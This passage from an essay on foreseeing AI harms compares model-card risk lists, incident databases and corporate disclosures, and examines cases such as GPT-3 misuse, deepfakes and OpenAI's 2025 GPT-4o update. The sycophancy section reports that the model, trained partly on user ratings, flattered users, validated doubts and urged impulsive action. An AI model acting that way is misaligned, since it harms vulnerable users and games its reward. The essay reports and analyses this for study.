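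Measurement doesn't remove the need for judgement about severe harms either. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviews most major system cards. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), his review of Anthropic's November card, he complains that decisions about whether a model has crossed a risk threshold are still "a function of vibes", although he thinks most of them turn out well. So a developer cannot fairly dismiss work on emotional dependence because the estimates would rely on judgement, since its estimates for biological weapons do too.

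Which harms companies neglect is also less clear than either side suggests. Saeri and colleagues searched public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies and found that 85% of those developing general-purpose AI acknowledged discrimination as a risk, while only 15% acknowledged misalignment. That looks like the opposite of the frameworks' priorities. But a company that mentions discrimination in its annual report may not test for it, and the sample left out several leading developers because they were not publicly listed.

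The two groups of harms also overlap. The specialists in the survey put false information among the five most severe risks, and the EU code requires developers to examine manipulation alongside weapons. A test of whether a model can change people's beliefs over a long conversation would help developers assess both election interference and the case of the lonely widower, though the two would need different measures of harm.

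The case for prioritizing severe harms is strongest when a company is deciding whether to release a model at all, because that may be its last chance to prevent them. It is a much weaker reason to leave common harms untested. OpenAI published its benchmarks for emotional reliance less than three months after releasing GPT-5. If it had started a little earlier, it could probably have had them ready for the launch without reassigning anyone who was testing for biological weapons risks.

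## Did the predicted harms match what happened?

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks developers describe in model cards, the risks researchers list in taxonomies, and the share of actual harms that journalists report.

The developers' expectations came from model cards on Hugging Face, a website where companies and individuals share AI models. In July 2024 it held 461,181 cards, and 64,116 of them had a section on risks, limitations or something similar. About 85% of these sections had no substance, nearly always because the developer had left the site's template unfilled. In the other 9,668, developers mentioned 37,401 risks. Developers often reuse an earlier model's card, so many of these risks were repeated, and removing the duplicates left 2,863.

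The researchers' expectations were the 967 risks then in the MIT repository, which collects risks from published frameworks. For what had actually happened, Rao and colleagues used the 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database in January 2025. They compared the three sources using the repository's seven domains:

| Domain | Developers' model cards | Researchers' lists | Reported incidents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
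| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | – | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | – | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | Under 1% | 7% | 2% |

(The two domains with a dash make up the researchers' remaining 40%.)

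Developers wrote mostly about problems they could observe in the model itself, such as biased or faulty output, and seldom about how other people might misuse it. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone accounted for 15% of incidents, nearly four times the share of developers' attention that went to all malicious use. Researchers gave misuse more attention than developers did, but they gave even more to socioeconomic and environmental harms, which rarely appeared among the incidents.

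Some of the risks on the cards were also too vague to be useful. One entry, for a model that makes videos, reads "outputs realistic faces", with no mention of how the faces might be used or who might be harmed. By contrast, the incident database describes scammers using deepfake videos, which imitate real people, to take thousands of dollars from immigrants in Canada.

Rao and colleagues conclude that developers and researchers both have blind spots for malicious use and misinformation. Their figures are good evidence of what people write about, but weak evidence of how well they predict harms.

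### Why the comparison is a weak test

Malicious uses made up four of the 21 risks (19%) on DeepMind's 2021 list, but the team wasn't predicting that they would make up the same share of future harms. A list needs only one entry on fraud to cover it, so the number of entries doesn't show how common the team expected fraud to be. The team labelled all four malicious uses as anticipated, and fraud and disinformation have since become common in the incident reports. That looks like successful foresight, even though many of the cases involve faked voices and videos, which the list left out because it was about text.

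The comparison also doesn't match predictions with later events, because the cards date from July 2024 and many of the incidents are older. Wei and Zhou (2022), in *AI Ethics Issues in Real World*, had already analysed 150 incidents from 2010 to 2021, mostly from the same database. The comparison doesn't match models with their own harms either. In one incident, a warehouse robot burst a can of bear spray and injured workers, which the developer of a language model had no reason to predict. A proper test would check whether each model's card mentioned the harm that model later caused.

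The incidents come largely from news reports. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* notes that the two main hand-edited databases define an incident as a single event, and that one of them, AIAAIC, requires it to be "sudden", which would exclude a person's gradual dependence on a chatbot. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that reporting favours acute events with legal consequences over slow or private harms. The low share for socioeconomic harm may therefore reflect news coverage more than how often such harm occurs. Rao and colleagues accept this, and call the researchers' interest in such harms forward-looking.

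Shares can also change without any change in the harm itself. If 22 of 100 incidents involve misuse and the number of other incidents halves, the share for misuse rises to 36% even though the number of misuse incidents stays the same. The database also grew from 869 incidents in January 2025 to 1,200 that October, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). TIME reported that during 2025, reports of misinformation and discrimination fell while reports of harm from people's interaction with chatbots rose. Researchers who had seemed too worried about overreliance in January would therefore have seemed more justified by December.

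The language model GPT-4o identified the risks on the cards and assigned them to domains, agreeing with human coders on 84% of a sample of 50. It also sorted the incidents, but for the researchers' list Rao and colleagues used labels that people had already assigned. When they tested GPT-4o on that list, it matched those labels 83% of the time, and most of its errors involved misuse, misinformation or system failures. Errors on this scale could explain the gap between 10% and 13% for misinformation, but are unlikely to explain why developers mention misuse so much less often than it appears in the news.

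### Six cases or four million?

The number of recorded incidents can be far lower than the number of times a harm occurs. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how often chatbots in the United States encourage suicide or self-harm, or fail to discourage it, when users seek support. For 2025, they estimated about 4 million such conversations, while the AI Incident Database held six matching reports about individuals, along with some safety tests and general warnings.

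They reached it in three steps:

1. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.
2. Applying this rate to the estimated American users of all the main chatbots gives about 12 million such conversations in 2025.
3. OpenAI had also published results on how often its models responded badly. From these, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that about 60% of responses were undesirable until July, 20% in August and September, and 8% after that. Combining these rates with the number of conversations each month gives about 4 million.

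The total is rough and probably too high, because OpenAI measured the responses on conversations it considered challenging, where a model is more likely to fail. Other companies' chatbots may also behave differently. The two figures also count different things. Most bad replies presumably don't injure anyone, whereas newspapers usually report a case because somebody was hurt.

The estimate is still useful because it separates how dangerous each conversation is from how many conversations there are. For 2024, the same method gives 2.4 million bad responses in 4 million conversations, or 60%. In 2025 the rate fell to about 33%, but the total number of bad responses rose because there were three times as many of these conversations. Predictions made in 2023 that chatbots would become safer and that they would do more harm could therefore both have been right.

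### Were the harms already on the lists?

Another way to judge the lists is to look for incidents that fit none of their headings. For *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, two researchers classified 499 incidents by hand and found 41 kinds of harm. Only one, which they named "overburdening ecosystems", was missing from the earlier work they had reviewed. It describes what happened when people sent several magazines so many machine-written stories that editors closed their online submission pages. The researchers attributed only six incidents to a plausible use that the developer had failed to anticipate, compared with 198 to malicious use.

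Most of the harms reported in the news belonged to a kind that somebody had already named. This is a better result for the lists than the catalog suggests, but the test was fairly easy. The researchers started with categories from two existing taxonomies, so they were likely to find harms that fitted them. One of those taxonomies, by Abercrombie and colleagues, was based partly on incidents from AIAAIC, which also supplied many of the 499 cases. Outsiders also can't know what a developer had privately anticipated.

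The lists showed less about who would be hurt, and studies of older incidents could mislead people about this. In *Decoding Real-World Artificial Intelligence Incidents*, Velázquez and colleagues (2024) used language models to classify 639 reports about AI of all kinds. They traced most incidents to the way people interacted with a system. Most of the harm was not malicious, and it usually fell on the person using the system. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* found that most generative AI incidents instead hurt people who had never used the system, such as the subject of a pornographic deepfake.

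The difference in technology probably explains much of this, although one team sorted its cases with language models and the other by reading them. Anyone who had relied on the older record to plan for chatbots would also have underestimated harms to mental health. Wei and Zhou found only four incidents involving mental health among the 150 up to 2021, the fewest for any of their eight kinds of problem.

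### Did companies warn of the harm beforehand?

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a proper test by comparing incidents with what the same company had written earlier. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must tell investors about their important risks and can be liable for misleading statements. The researchers collected filings from 328 companies that had provided or used AI systems involved in incidents. For 1,901 incidents, they could check whether the company had mentioned that type of risk beforehand and whether it did so in its next filing.

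| Incidents | Number | Risk mentioned beforehand | Mentioned only afterwards | Never mentioned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 1,901 | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| System failures | 796 | 62% | 5% | 33% |
| Social system harms | 169 | 1% | 1% | 98% |

"Social system harms" here are disinformation, surveillance, damage to the information people rely on, and the concentration of power. In November 2024, for example, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Alphabet, Google's parent company, did not mention this type of risk in its filings before or afterwards. In the same month, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk Alphabet had warned investors about.

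The number of risks each company mentions cannot by itself explain the gap. When Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents in the same year, 29% of social system harms appeared to have had a warning, compared with 1% in the actual data.

But a company can foresee a harm and leave it out of its disclosures. The legal test is whether the information would matter to a reasonable investor, and Alphabet might have known that a change would hurt small news sites but expected no effect on its own profits. The study is therefore stronger evidence of which harms companies have a reason to disclose than of which harms they can foresee. Allmendinger and colleagues also interpret it this way, and suggest that fines could make harm to the public matter to investors.

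The share of incidents whose risk the company had never mentioned fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Some of this drop may reflect broader wording rather than better foresight, since almost half of the valid matches relied on a general sentence about the company's AI. Similarly, after the regulator issued guidance on cybersecurity in 2011, companies began to disclose that risk whether or not they were especially exposed to it, and their warnings became less useful for predicting later breaches.

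Only about 1% of the incidents led a company to revise its warning to mention the product, technology or harm involved. The sample leaves out private companies such as OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet. Daniele Quercia co-wrote this study, the catalog and the 2024 analysis by Velázquez and colleagues, so the three are not fully independent.

### GPT-3 and the misuse that OpenAI expected

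A company's account of one release can show what the staff prepared for and why, which a comparison of categories cannot. OpenAI began giving outside developers access to GPT-3 in June 2020, and its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes the next two years.

The company had focused particularly on influence operations, organised attempts to manipulate public opinion. In earlier operations, people had written long misleading articles by hand, so staff worried that GPT-3 would produce them cheaply. They limited the length of its output and designed their rules and detection systems around expected dangers such as misleading political content.

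OpenAI later stopped hundreds of people and groups from misusing GPT-3 for purposes that ranged far beyond political disinformation. Some used it to write spam promoting dubious medical products, and others to role-play racist fantasies. The company admits that it either hadn't anticipated such uses or "didn't expect [them] to be so prevalent".

Those are different mistakes, and the company doesn't say which use belongs to which. Medical spam was probably the second kind, since OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 had named spam as a possible misuse. Racist role-play is harder to classify. Researchers knew the model could produce racist text, but they mostly worried about people who would be hurt by reading it. In this case users wanted the text, which the staff may not have foreseen even if they expected the model to produce it.

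The limit on length failed for another reason. When OpenAI allowed longer texts in a pilot study, it found that the limit had made little difference to how often people broke its rules. It came to think that short posts drawing attention to misleading content could be more dangerous than long articles. The staff had reasonably anticipated influence operations but guessed wrongly how the harm would come about. If they had written out each step leading to that harm, they might have asked sooner whether length mattered.

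The original worry may still have been justified. OpenAI started with a small group of users and reviewed what they planned to build, which may have kept propagandists away. Skilled propagandists may also have escaped detection. Effective precautions can make an accurate warning look like a false alarm, and OpenAI published no figures that would help to tell which this was.

The available tests had not prepared OpenAI for real misuse either. Some used multiple-choice questions, although customers were asking the model to write text. Others used prompts unlike anything people typed, or left out erotic content, which OpenAI found often accompanied misuse.

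### The deepfakes that researchers prepared for

Researchers who build deepfake detectors also focused on political harms. In *The Deepfakes We Missed*, Raza (2026) classified 438 detection papers from 2017 to 2025. Of the 389 that dealt with a specific threat, 276 (71%) were about faked videos of public figures. Only one was about faked intimate images of classmates, colleagues or acquaintances, and none was about detecting a fake during a live call.

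Harm from deepfakes grew outside elections, in sexual abuse and fraud. In 2024, police investigated sexual deepfakes at more than 500 South Korean schools, and over 80% of the suspects they identified were minors. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, assessed 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. Fraudsters cloned the voices of victims' relatives to demand money. Raza found no documented case in which a deepfake video decided any of the major elections of 2024.

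Sexual deepfakes were foreseeable, since the word "deepfake" comes from a Reddit user who released fake pornographic videos of celebrities in 2017. Raza argues that researchers study the harms they have data for. They can freely share manipulated videos of politicians' faces, but they can't share intimate images of real victims and aren't allowed to collect images of child abuse. Researchers who study political video can therefore report results on standard tests, while those who study sexual deepfakes, the more common harm, have to justify their whole method.

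The evidence is less clear-cut than the paper's title suggests. Raza's keyword search found few papers at conferences on security and human-computer interaction, where researchers may treat sexual deepfakes as a problem for platforms rather than for detectors. It is also very hard to prove whether one video changed an election, and a faked audio recording circulated just before Slovakia's 2023 vote. But even if the search missed many papers on intimate images, there would still be far fewer of them than papers on political video.

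### The update that users liked

OpenAI had a better chance of catching GPT-4o's sycophancy, because it controlled the product and some of its testers had used the new version before release. The update, which it rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025, made the model markedly more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

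The model's sycophancy came partly from its training. During reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately.

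Before release, the update went through several kinds of review:

| Review | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good, but none of the release tests tracked sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off" |

OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's published rules for its models explicitly discouraged it. But nobody had told the testers to look for it, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Managers gave more weight to good quantitative results than to the testers' vague concerns, and released the update. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version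 on Monday.

The user trial was a poor check for sycophancy because it measured users' approval, which the update had partly been trained on. If people reward flattery in thumbs-up ratings, they will probably reward it again when they compare two versions. Adding more users would have made the result more precise, but the trial would have been no better at detecting sycophancy.

OpenAI calls the decision to launch "the wrong call". It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even when the ratings look good. OpenAI published this account of its own mistake within a week, and no outside investigator has confirmed the details, but the account is unusually frank about who had doubts and why managers set them aside.

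### Four years of warnings

Sycophancy matters more when people depend on a chatbot, and OpenAI also had researchers studying emotional reliance. That work had not yet become part of the release process. The idea itself was far from new:

| Date | Warning or test |
| --- | --- |
| 2021 | DeepMind's list warns that users may treat chatbots as human, and briefly mentions addictive applications |
| March 2023 | OpenAI discusses overreliance on GPT-4, but mainly as misplaced trust and loss of skills |
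| Summer 2023 | News consumers and content creators write stories about addiction to AI |
| 2024 | Abercrombie and colleagues list addiction as a specific harm |
| August 2024 | OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o warns that users may form social relationships with the model and need other people less |
| April 2025 | OpenAI releases the sycophantic update without a release test for either problem |
| October 2025 | OpenAI adds tests for emotional reliance |

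The August 2024 warning, which came eight months before the update, describes the widower's situation almost exactly. OpenAI says in its defence that people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a main focus. That makes the low priority in 2023 easier to understand. But by 2025 the company could see how people were using its product, so the growth in personal conversations was itself a reason to move the research into testing.

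Users remained attached to the model after the update was removed. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many users complained that the new model had forgotten their rapport and could not follow the private language they had developed with the old one. OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for paying customers, and in October it announced a version of ChatGPT with a personality closer to what people had liked. Some of those customers may have preferred a warmer style, while others may have been dependent on the model. A company can't tell the two groups apart by looking only at satisfaction and demand.

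By late 2026, outside researchers as well as developers were testing for such problems. *FIGS* (2026), a benchmark published in September, tests for sycophancy over several turns of conversation and separately checks whether a model can still offer appropriate support. With its ordinary prompt, GPT-6 Astra failed about 27% of the 390 sycophancy samples and GPT-5.6 Sol about 54%. For every model, the most common fault was giving in to pressure from the user.

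Astra's failure rate fell to 3% with a prompt that the benchmark labels "factual". A model's sycophancy therefore depends heavily on its instructions, so a good result for the developer's own chat product may not hold for a companion app that uses the same model.

### Four ways to miss a harm

These cases are often lumped together as failures to anticipate, but people went wrong at different points, and the remedies differ.

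| What went wrong | Example | What might have helped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody imagined the harm | Machine-written stories overwhelm magazines | Watching for unfamiliar complaints soon after release |
| People imagined it but thought it would be rare | Spam for dubious medical products, written with GPT-3 | A small trial, with records of what people actually do |
| People imagined it but did not test for it | Emotional reliance on GPT-4o | A release test with a result that can stop a launch |
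| Someone noticed it but managers overruled them | Testers' unease about the GPT-4o update | A rule that lets testers delay a launch |

It is unclear whether the harm to magazines was unforeseen. It was missing from the lists that researchers reviewed, but an editor who read about GPT-3 in 2020 may well have expected it. A harm often seems unforeseen because nobody asked the people likely to foresee it.

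Most methods for anticipating harm, from taxonomies to tools such as Farsight, address only the first row. That row is a reasonable concern because, as *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) explains, researchers can predict a large model's overall performance fairly well but not its specific abilities. In the best-documented cases, however, someone had already listed the harm or something close to it. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI's staff had already thought of sycophancy, so they needed a test for it rather than a longer list of harms.

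This may partly reflect what evidence exists. Companies can easily write about a risk they discussed and then neglected, because they have documents and meetings to look back on. There are no such records of a harm that nobody has yet imagined, and it may not be in any incident database either.

The third and fourth failures can also reinforce each other. Without a test for sycophancy, the testers had only a feeling to weigh against favourable ratings. Going ahead would have been much harder for managers if a test had shown that the new version agreed with users' false statements twice as often as the old one.

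Hindsight makes the managers' decision to ignore the testers' unease look worse than it may have looked at the time. As a hypothetical example, suppose testers feel uneasy about ten updates and only one turns out to be harmful. A rule that delays each of these updates by a week would add ten weeks of delay in total to prevent one bad release. That seems reasonable for changes to a chatbot's personality, which nobody urgently needs, but the delays would do more harm if the updates also fixed security flaws. OpenAI does not report how often its testers had felt the same unease about updates that proved harmless, so it is hard to judge how clear the warning was.

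## Can the list of harms ever be complete?

Most of the harms that have reached the news are of a kind that somebody had already listed. This suggests the lists are good, but it can't show that they are complete, because harms nobody has noticed don't reach the news. A general-purpose model also has so many uses that any list may miss some harms.

### Kinds of harm and cases of harm

The AHA! tool produced about 820 harm statements for each of five narrow scenarios, such as screening job applicants. For 100 uses of similar complexity, the same method would produce about 82,000 statements. A reviewer who spent a minute on each would need about 1,370 hours, or 34 working weeks.

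Chat models have far more than 100 uses. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) sorted a million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude by task and found thousands of groups, including dream interpretation, traffic planning and fantasy role-playing games. For 3,000 uses, AHA! would produce about 2.5 million statements, which would take one person more than 20 years to review. A large developer could pay a couple of dozen people to review them in a year, but by then the company would probably have replaced the model, and users would have found new uses for it.

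Most of the statements would repeat one another, though. Buçinca and colleagues sorted their 4,113 completions into just over 50 kinds of harm, in eight categories. Another use may add hundreds of statements but no new kinds of harm. A list of kinds may therefore already be close to complete, which would explain why so few of the harms in the news were missing from earlier lists.

A list of broad categories, such as "loss of housing", is too coarse to prevent much harm. That category covers both the tenant who gets the wrong deadline from a chatbot and the tenant whose polite letter provokes the landlord, and the two need different remedies. Buçinca and colleagues note that damage to one doctor's reputation has very different consequences from damage to the whole medical profession's, so they counted the two separately. A list this detailed has no obvious end. Wang and colleagues report that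 the 42 participants in the Farsight study came up with 895 different harms for a few simple AI features, and anyone could add more by thinking of another stakeholder or circumstance.

### Facts the model doesn't have

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that whether a model's output is dangerous usually depends on facts the model doesn't have. A phishing email might warn an employee about a deadline and ask them to open an attachment. Honest emails do the same, and the malicious part is in the attachment, which the model has no access to. Developers therefore can't be sure of preventing a model from writing phishing emails unless they prevent it from writing emails at all.

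Disinformation has the same problem. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research which found that true but misleading social media posts caused about 50 times as much vaccine hesitancy as false ones. A propagandist could therefore ask a model for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context afterwards.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used. They originally made another exception for sexual images created without the subject's consent, but withdrew it when a reader pointed out that a model can't detect whether the subject consented.

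This argument is strong on preventing harm but weaker on foreseeing it. A developer can put phishing on its list even if its model can't recognise a phishing email. The missing facts limit foresight only when they determine what the harm is, as when a tenant loses their home after sending a letter requesting repairs because local law lets landlords retaliate. Narayanan and Kapoor also limit their main claim to misuse, and accept that testing models makes sense for harms such as wrong legal advice. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, holds that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or its surroundings. That seems right, and the two positions are closer than their titles suggest.

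Some of the context is also more visible to models than it was in early 2024. A model working as an agent may both write the email and build the fake web page, so it has access to both parts of the fraud. But a fraudster can still split the work between two companies' models.

### Uses that change after release

People find new uses for a system once they have it. Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020), in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, give the example of sentiment classifiers. Developers first built these programs to judge whether product reviews were favourable, and others later used them to predict whether people were suicidal. Mistakes matter much more in the second use, where someone may be in danger.

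The way people use a model can also shift without any new use appearing. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 working paper by the Harvard economist David Deming and OpenAI's economic research team, covers conversations from about May 2024 to June 2025. Silicon Canals reports that messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to more than 70% of the total in that period. This was mainly because existing users changed their habits. A list of harms from mid-2024 might have needed no new entries a year later, but a team that had ranked the harms with office workers in mind would have had the wrong priorities.

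*AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) gives a rough idea of how much an incomplete list of uses matters. Of the incidents it analysed, 30.9% involved irresponsible use, unintended use or overreliance. More than half involved an unreliable model, and 15.1% involved both. Developers can look for unreliable answers without knowing every use, so they could still have investigated many of these failures with an incomplete list.

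Sometimes an improvement changes what people do. CCC's task force describes the Jevons paradox, in which greater efficiency encourages so much extra use that it cancels the saving. Driverless cars may cause less pollution per mile but more in total, which nobody could discover by testing one car. To use invented figures, if each car emits 20% less per mile and people travel 40% further, total emissions rise by 12% (0.8 × 1.4 = 1.12).

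Systemic harms are harms that appear only when many uses add up. Anthropic found one when many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the company's rules, but together the conversations were part of an organised abuse of the service, and Anthropic removed the accounts.

Effects can also add up inside one product, as in the cascades that Neumann and Singh describe. A test of the whole product may reveal such an effect but not its cause, and testing every combination of parts quickly becomes impossible. A product with 20 optional parts, each on or off, has more than a million possible versions (2²⁰).

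However, it may be fairly easy to anticipate a harm by reasoning, even if testing would almost never reveal it. For example, an economist who knows about the Jevons paradox can ask what would happen if everybody used a product twice as much. Systemic harms are therefore a better argument against relying on tests than against making lists.

### Too early to know, too late to change

In 1980, the British technology scholar David Collingridge described a more basic difficulty. He argued that people can control a technology in its early stages but don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so, and that by the time the harms are clear, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that early technologies are still changing, and that their effects become evident only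 as people deploy them widely and build them into social and economic life. If so, no amount of work before release could complete the list of harms, because some of the relevant facts don't exist yet.

The second half of the dilemma fits AI models less well than it fits nuclear power stations, which Collingridge also studied. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update to GPT-4o within days, and nobody can rebuild a reactor that fast. But a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, can't take back the copies. Even a model kept on the company's own computers becomes hard to withdraw once other businesses depend on it and users grow attached to it, as many did to GPT-4o.

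Genus and Stirling complain that people cite Collingridge's dilemma far more often than they engage with his answers to it. He recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes are quick to discover and cheap to correct, and keeping several options open so that nobody depends on one. He preferred many small units to a few large ones, even if that meant losing some economies of scale. He also warned that competition can narrow the options, and that experts working for large organisations tend to be too optimistic.

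For the housing charity, this might mean keeping its phone line open and choosing software that lets it switch to another company's model. Both cost money, but they limit the damage from harms missing from the charity's list. They do little for a tenant who has already lost a home, so the charity still needs to foresee as many irreversible harms as it can.

Collingridge also wanted affected people to have a say in decisions about technology. But Genus and Stirling point out that he never explained how to decide who counts as affected. A team can't consult a group it hasn't thought of, so his method also depends on a list that may be incomplete.

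### How much is missing?

One way to look for gaps in a list of harms is to compare it with a list made by other people. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), a study of attacks on Anthropic's language models, found many of the same categories of harm as testers of the image generator DALL-E 2. But the DALL-E 2 testers had also considered copyright and trademarks, which the Anthropic team had neither found nor looked for.

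Capture-recapture is a way to turn such a comparison into a number. Suppose an ecologist catches 100 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. Later the ecologist catches another 100, of which 20 have marks. If the second catch is typical, about 20% of all the fish in the lake have marks, so there are about 500 fish. The general formula is:

estimated total = (number in first sample × number in second sample) ÷ number in both

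*Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* applied the same formula to two sets of records. Software engineers use the idea to decide whether to keep inspecting a document for defects. If most of the defects found appear on only one inspector's list, many others probably remain (*Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment*, 2014).

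AHA! also had two "inspectors", the crowd workers and GPT-3. In the scenario about checking employees' emails, the two shared an average of 8.58 kinds of harm per stakeholder, so the formula gives a total of 22.4 (13.67 × 14.08 ÷ 8.58). Together they found 19.17, which suggests that they missed about three. The same calculation works for the other scenarios:

| Scenario | Crowd | GPT-3 | Together | Shared | Estimated total | Share found |
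| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checking employees' emails | 13.67 | 14.08 | 19.17 | 8.58 | 22.4 | 85% |
| Moderating social media | 13.92 | 12.92 | 18.46 | 8.38 | 21.5 | 86% |
| Diagnosing disease | 8.23 | 7.65 | 11.00 | 4.88 | 12.9 | 85% |
| Hiring | 11.09 | 10.91 | 13.58 | 8.42 | 14.4 | 95% |
| Loan applications | 9.00 | 10.27 | 13.72 | 5.55 | 16.7 | 82% |

The estimates are only an illustration and were not made by Buçinca and colleagues. A proper calculation would apply the formula to each stakeholder's harms and then average the results.

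A share of 85% sounds reassuring, but the formula relies on four conditions that harms don't meet very well:

- The two sources must be independent. The crowd and GPT-3 completed the same vignettes, and GPT-3 had learned from text that people wrote.
- Every item must have the same chance of turning up. Lost jobs come to mind more easily than, say, a gradual loss of trust among colleagues.
- The items must be easy to match. Whether two descriptions count as the same kind of harm depends on how broadly the researchers define each kind.
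- The total must stay fixed during the count, but new uses can create new harms.

When two sources tend to find the same things, they overlap more than they would by chance, and the estimate comes out too low. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* warns of this when the same doctors supply information to both sources.

Every vignette described the AI making a mistake, so neither the crowd nor GPT-3 was asked about harms from systems that work correctly. An email checker that works perfectly, for example, could still make employees afraid to complain about a manager. If there were ten such kinds of harm and neither source thought of any, the true total would be about 32, and the share found would fall from 85% to 59%. The estimate would stay at 22.4, because the formula can't count harms that neither source had any chance of finding.

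Differences between the sources can have the opposite effect. The crowd wrote more about legal trouble and damaged reputations, while GPT-3 wrote more about poor service and lost opportunities. If each source specialises, they share fewer kinds of harm and the estimate is too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes an extreme case in a mathematical text. Authors cite a result by its label or its name but seldom by both, so two searches, one for each form of citation, overlapped little.

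Two lists can't show which of these effects is larger. According to *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, nobody can directly test whether the sources are independent or whether every case has the same chance of appearing. The French review of health databases recommends at least three sources. For the email checker, the most useful third source would probably be employees whose emails it reads, because they are less likely to miss the same harms as the other two sources.

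*STADS* (2018) applies related methods from ecology to software testing, and notes that one widely used estimator gives a lower bound on the number of species. A team can reasonably treat an estimate of the number of harms as a lower bound too, provided the sources don't specialise much. The estimate can then show that the team's list is too short, but not that it is complete.

### When "we can't anticipate everything" is an excuse

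Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist who directs CASMI, a centre for AI safety at Northwestern University, accepts that no list will be complete. In the centre's *Suite of Approaches That Can Be Applied to Uncover Possible Harm*, he complains that companies say "we can't anticipate everything" and then don't try to anticipate anything. They reason that missing a harm is nobody's fault, since it's impossible to find them all.

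Hammond recommends three techniques. Developers can look up what went wrong with similar products in sources such as the AI Incident Database. They can change an assumption about the business and see which harms disappear. They can also ask potential users to write scenarios about good and bad outcomes, as Kieslich and colleagues did. He admits that a new product may have no useful precedents and that none of the techniques is sure to work.

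Hammond's example of changing an assumption is a Facebook that charges a subscription. The company would no longer need to keep people on the site, so he thinks the business model would no longer make users prone to addiction. That seems too optimistic, since a lonely man who depends on a companion chatbot is unlikely to cancel his subscription. The exercise is still useful, because asking who pays and for what would lead a team to notice this.

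Social media provides some support for Hammond's main complaint. Davies and colleagues recount that early studies inside Facebook and Instagram found that simple changes to feed design could reduce harm to teenagers' mental health. Because these changes also reduced advertising revenue, the companies closed the teams that had done the research and never made the changes widely. A more complete list of harms would not have helped, since the companies already knew about this one.

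Boyarskaya and colleagues are more concerned with people who do try to anticipate harms. They borrow the phrase "failures of imagination" from the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, and treat these failures as something better methods can reduce. They read the impact statements of 35 papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2020 and found recurring mistakes. Some researchers counted only war or mass disaster as harm. Others blamed any harm on future users, or assumed that a technical advance must be good for society. One paper stated that a failure of its method would confuse researchers or engineers but have no negative consequences for society.

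These mistakes have little to do with the number of possible uses, and researchers can correct them by asking better questions. Boyarskaya and colleagues suggest asking who could be affected, including people who never use the system, how much control those people have, and how the harm would happen. They add that checklists can limit imagination.

Their paper argues for this approach without testing it. The best evidence comes from later experiments, such as Johnson and Heidari's classroom study, in which filling in an assessment drew students' attention to new harms. A better method can therefore reduce the number of harms missed, but Collingridge's dilemma remains because the method can't supply facts that don't exist yet.

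### Allowing some uses and blocking others

A developer can also make the task smaller by limiting how people can use the model. Boyarskaya and colleagues distinguish between allow lists, which permit only certain uses, and block lists, which forbid certain uses and permit the rest.

An allow list is safer when developers can't predict the harm, because it excludes uses they have not examined. But the permitted uses may not meet everybody's needs. If a company allowed programming and translation but not housing advice, tenants would lose a free source of help, while programmers would hardly notice. An allow list also removes much of what makes a general-purpose model valuable, so a company that sells such a model has little reason to adopt a strict list.

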